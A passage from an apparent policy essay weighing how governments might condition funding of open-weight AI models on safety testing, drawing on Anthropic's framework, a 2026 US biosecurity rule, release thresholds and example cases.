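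Developers would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the test was shown to work, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. The rule would cover open and closed models from any country and exempt weaker ones, including those from universities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark MacCarthy also want equal testing.

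Anthropic's formal proposal covers fewer developers than Amodei's statement suggests. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) would regulate only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Ai2's entire award is $152 million, so Ai2 could train a dangerous model without being regulated under the framework. A month later, Amodei called for mandatory tests of "all sufficiently capable models", which would include such a model from Ai2. The framework does allow that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

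Open developers have reason to complain that the same test would affect them more. Anthropic's framework judges a model's risk as deployed, with its safeguards working. If a hosted model fails, the company can tighten a filter or restrict its customers and try again. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards, so a sensible tester would test an open model without them. The same model could therefore pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. The different results would reflect a real difference in risk, but they would still look suspicious if closed-model companies paid for most of the testing, so the open-source seats on Hassabis's board are important.

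The larger weakness is jurisdiction. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which means including China. MacCarthy would require all models, including foreign ones, to pass a test before entering the American market, and argues that exempting open models removes a reason for China to cooperate. That condition might influence a company that wants American customers, but a developer that releases its weights for free and sells nothing in the United States has little to lose.

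### Conditions on grants, and supervised access

In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the White House to make federal contracts conditional on a completed evaluation and a "greenlight for release" (ARI, 2026). A science agency could write the same condition into a grant, with staged release for the models that need it. Özcan and colleagues favour a staged approach in which most models would stay open, but those above a safety threshold that were clearly useful to science would go only to verified researchers.

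At present the developer alone decides whether to release a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI tested gpt-oss against its own rules without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Under a grant condition, the developer would no longer make that decision. A government can impose such a condition more easily than a licence because the developer agrees to it. The condition should cover only the funded model, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government may not use a grant to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

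Grant conditions apply only to developers who take the money. Meta and Moonshot could publish without review while Ai2 waited for a reviewer. That is a good reason not to rely on grant conditions alone, but a funder is still responsible for what it pays people to make.

Supervised access can take two forms. Approved researchers can download the weights under an agreement, much as they obtain sensitive health data from UK Biobank or dbGaP, an American archive of genetic studies. Alternatively, they can experiment on the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that does not give them the raw weights. Each downloaded copy can leak. A sandbox limits this risk, but it restricts researchers to the experiments its operators support.

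Sandboxes are also expensive to run. A large model on eight processors at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000 a year, so giving 20 teams their own copy would cost $2.8 million a year, excluding staff. Open weights cost the funder almost nothing after release. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that eventually no level of openness may be safe for capable models, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

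### A biosecurity rule with the same structure

American biology funding offers a recent precedent for conditional grants. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, replacing earlier rules on risky experiments. It forbids federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a virus or other biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting vaccines. Work that could lead to such a result needs a review, which has five steps:

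1. Before applying, the lead scientist decides whether the project might fall under the policy and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, a university committee of at least five experts helps the scientist weigh the risks and benefits.
3. If the agency is considering the proposal, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A federal review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
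4. If the agency funds the work, the plan becomes a term of the grant, and the committee checks it at least once a year.
5. If the experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

Scientists and universities that break the rules can lose their current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk.

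Most of this would transfer well to AI. Reviewers see the project before the money is spent, which avoids much of the resentment that arose over the 2011 bird flu papers, and scientists know what to do if a result surprises them. But the policy provides no appeal process. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will fund.

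The government also announced the condition before the reviewers were ready. Federally funded work that might be dangerous remains suspended until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the reviews. They have 180 days to write the guidance, so the suspension, which President Trump ordered in May 2025, could last until January 2027. An AI funder should have testers in place before it makes any grant conditional on testing.

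### Terms that a laboratory could work with

A workable condition for AI would need an answer to each of the questions below. The terms in the middle column are suggestions.

| Question | Possible term | Nearest rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The laboratory first, then outside testers whom the funder assigns | Anthropic: random assignment of highly rated evaluators |
| Against what threshold? | The best weights already public, plus a fixed ceiling | OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival open models |
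| How long does it take? | Two weeks for an initial screen, 60 days for a full test | Hassabis: up to 30 days; United States Government: 90 days |
| Who pays? | The funder, from a separate budget | Anthropic: government money or a common industry fund |
| What follows a failed test? | Staged release and a new test within six months | Özcan and colleagues: verified researchers only |
| How does a researcher appeal? | To an independent panel within 30 days, then to a court | Anthropic: fast court review |

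The outside testers should receive the model with its refusals removed and try to make it more dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A laboratory that could choose its own testers might choose lenient ones. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests assigning testers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist, so at first a government institute would probably do most of the testing.

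Testing costs little compared with the budget of a large model. The AI Security Institute estimates that one long attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so ten attempts on each of 20 simulated networks would cost $9,200. Experts' time and the extra training would cost far more, but even a $1 million evaluation would cost less than 1% of Ai2's award. The same evaluation could cost many times the budget of a doctoral student's project. The initial screen therefore has to be nearly free, and most projects should need nothing else.

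For the threshold, let *c* be the model's score on a test of dangerous ability and *b* the score of the best weights already public. Let *m* be the increase the funder will tolerate and *T* a fixed ceiling. The funder holds back the weights if

*c* > *b* + *m*, or if *c* > *b* and *c* > *T*.

The first condition catches a large jump, and the second stops a series of small increases from adding up to a large one. On the simulated company network, for example, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. If *m* were 3 and *T* were 15, a public model that reached step 13 could have been released before Kimi K3 came out, but one that reached step 16 could not. Once anyone could download Kimi K3, which averaged step 17, the model at step 16 could have been released too, because holding it back would no longer have protected anyone. A real rule would need to apply the same principle to several tests in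 each field.

A hold on a model's release should expire, because open models follow the closed frontier closely enough that another developer may well publish something equivalent within a year. If the laboratory had to prove each time that circumstances had changed, a temporary hold could easily become permanent. The funder should instead have to retest the model or allow its release.

A laboratory whose model fails the test can still publish the paper and the harmless parts of the data, and let approved researchers study the weights. It can release an earlier training checkpoint instead if that one passes. It can also filter the training data and train again, though a public project may not have the money. Releasing everything except the final weights may be unsafe, because a well-equipped group could use the complete data and code to rebuild the model.

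The laboratory should keep its grant after an honest failure, or it will have a reason not to look hard for danger. The biosecurity policy can punish scientists who fail to recognise a dangerous result as well as those who hide one. This is too harsh for AI, where testers regularly find abilities that a model's developers missed, so severe penalties should be reserved for concealment.

An appeal should let researchers argue that the testers made a mistake or that the weights of an equally capable model are already public. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could act only on a short list of violations and would have to ask a court to impose the remedy. That would protect well against a hostile agency, but a panel of outside scientists would settle an ordinary dispute over a test score more quickly and cheaply.

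### Five cases

The five designs can be compared on the same cases: a toolkit for evaluating models, a publicly funded model with 70 billion weights, a publicly funded model that turns out to be dangerous, a university's small biology model, and a university's modified version of a foreign open-weight model.

| Case | No conditions | Funding ceiling | Same test for all | Conditional grant | Supervised access |
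|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation toolkit | Fund and publish | Fund and publish | Publish without a test | Fund and publish without a test | Fund and publish |
| Public 70-billion-weight model | Fund and publish | Fund and publish while better weights are public | Publish, since it is below the frontier | Screen briefly, then publish | Publish, since it is not powerful enough to withhold |
| Public model that proves dangerous | The developer decides | No answer if the danger is a surprise | Withhold until it passes | Release in stages and retest | Approved researchers only |
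| Small biology model | Fund and publish | Fund and publish, because it is small | Usually exempt | Test if its purpose or data raises concern | Depends on whether "powerful" includes narrow skills |
| Modified foreign model | Fund and publish | Depends on whether the original model counts | Test if the change adds dangerous ability | Compare it with the original | Withhold only if the change adds danger |

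Under all five designs, the toolkit and the 70-billion-weight model would be published, assuming the model is about as capable as Apertus. Conditional grants would briefly delay the model. The dispute over whether safety policy threatens projects like Apertus is therefore mostly about how the rules define a powerful model.

### The dangerous public model

Openness conflicts with preventing harm when a publicly funded model fails its safety test. The funder has paid for an open model and scientists have planned their work around it, but publishing it would help attackers and could not be undone. Ai2's agreement with the NSF calls for fully open models, and the grant should specify whether openness or preventing harm takes priority if one of them fails.

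A hold, like a national restriction, prevents expected harm *h* a month for the *L* months before someone else publishes an equal model. If it also costs research worth *v* a month and the review costs *k*, it is worthwhile when

*L* × (*h* − *v*) > *k*.

Supporters of unconditional release think that *h* is small, or that *L* is close to zero because a Chinese company will soon publish something similar. Supporters of a hold think *h* could be enormous in biology even if a disaster is unlikely. Supervised access lets some research continue, which reduces *v* and strengthens the case for a hold. Nobody has good estimates of *h*, which is a reason to pay for better tests and to keep holds short.

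People also disagree about how far to trust officials. An official who can declare a model dangerous can do so for political reasons, and the government never published its evidence against Fable 5. A grant condition that includes outside testing and a right of appeal reduces this risk, but someone who expects officials to ignore their own rules may reasonably prefer no condition at all.

### The small biology model

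Training a model with one billion weights on 100 billion tokens of biological data takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than 1% of the EU's lower threshold and about 1/170,000 of the American one. The model would score far below any chatbot on a general benchmark, so Hassabis's plan would probably exempt it, and a funder with a size limit would be willing to fund it. It might still be more dangerous than Apertus if it were unusually good at predicting which mutations help a virus escape a vaccine.

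The biosecurity policy doesn't close this gap. It applies when scientists plan to create or modify a dangerous agent they designed on a computer, but it doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Instead, the policy sets up an interagency group to watch developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A university could therefore train the model with federal money and publish it, and would need a review only when someone in the laboratory wanted to make one of the viruses.

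That may be defensible on the evidence so far. Özcan and colleagues compare a report from the National Academies of Sciences on specialised biological tools with one from the RAND Corporation on general language models. RAND was much more worried, but both organisations concluded that making a biological weapon with AI's help still took substantial expertise. Heavy regulation of every biology model would burden much harmless work on crops, enzymes and cancer.

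A funder could use a narrower trigger by requiring the lead scientist to state in writing whether a model's purpose or training data makes it likely to help with any of the policy's seven outcomes. Most biologists could answer no in a paragraph, and the funder could audit a sample of the answers. But the vague wording that already worries pathogen researchers would be a bigger problem here, because a general protein-design tool has both harmless and harmful uses. The funder would have to publish examples of models that meet the trigger and models that don't.

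### The modified foreign model

A university that modifies Kimi K3 is responsible only for what it changes. If it teaches the model to read old Swahili newspapers, withholding the new version doesn't stop people from using the original's hacking skills. If it trains the model not to refuse requests, the added risk may also be small, because Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed. Training the model on unpublished data about toxins could add more risk, so the funder should test that version against the original.

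The legal status of such a model is less clear than its risk. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the federal exemption covers open-weight models made by American companies. It may not cover this one, because a university isn't a company and a model that is 99% Moonshot's work may not be American. The biosecurity policy's ban on foreign entities of concern depends mainly on where people do the research, so it probably doesn't cover downloading Chinese weights but could cover running a joint biology project in China.

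### When a review costs a laboratory its export exclusion

Conditional grants can also create a conflict with export rules. If a funder can refuse permission to publish, the laboratory may lose its exclusion from export controls for fundamental research. A laboratory whose grant has no safety condition would avoid this problem.

BIS could fix this by treating a fixed-deadline safety review the same way as the short delay it already allows for patents. Until it does, a funder can limit the damage by applying the condition only to the final weights and guaranteeing the team's right to publish its papers, code and ordinary data. A general law on testing might cause less trouble, because the researchers would not have accepted a restriction in a contract, but BIS hasn't said how it would treat such a law.

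### Conflicts that disappear

Other supposed conflicts depend on treating "open-source AI" as a single thing. A government can pay for PyTorch or Inspect without committing to publish frontier weights, and it can require a test for frontier weights without restricting either tool. Regulation makes some tools more useful, because regulators, companies and universities all need reliable ways to test models. The July letter calls for public investment in evaluation frameworks, and Anthropic, which refused to sign it, wants government money for independent evaluators. A government could fund both the frameworks and the evaluators without taking a side in the dispute over weights.

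Evaluation toolkits need to keep the software that runs a test separate from the test questions. The software can be public even when some of the questions are secret, either because they contain dangerous details or because developers would train their models on the answers. Hassabis wants the standards body to develop private tests to prevent such training. A university can use the public software with its own questions, and a government can use it with classified ones.

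Datasets can be divided in a similar way. A funder can pay for an open collection of texts in Romansh or Swahili and still keep detailed records of virus experiments under controlled access. This would be somewhat less convenient for biologists, but linguists could use the texts without applying for access.
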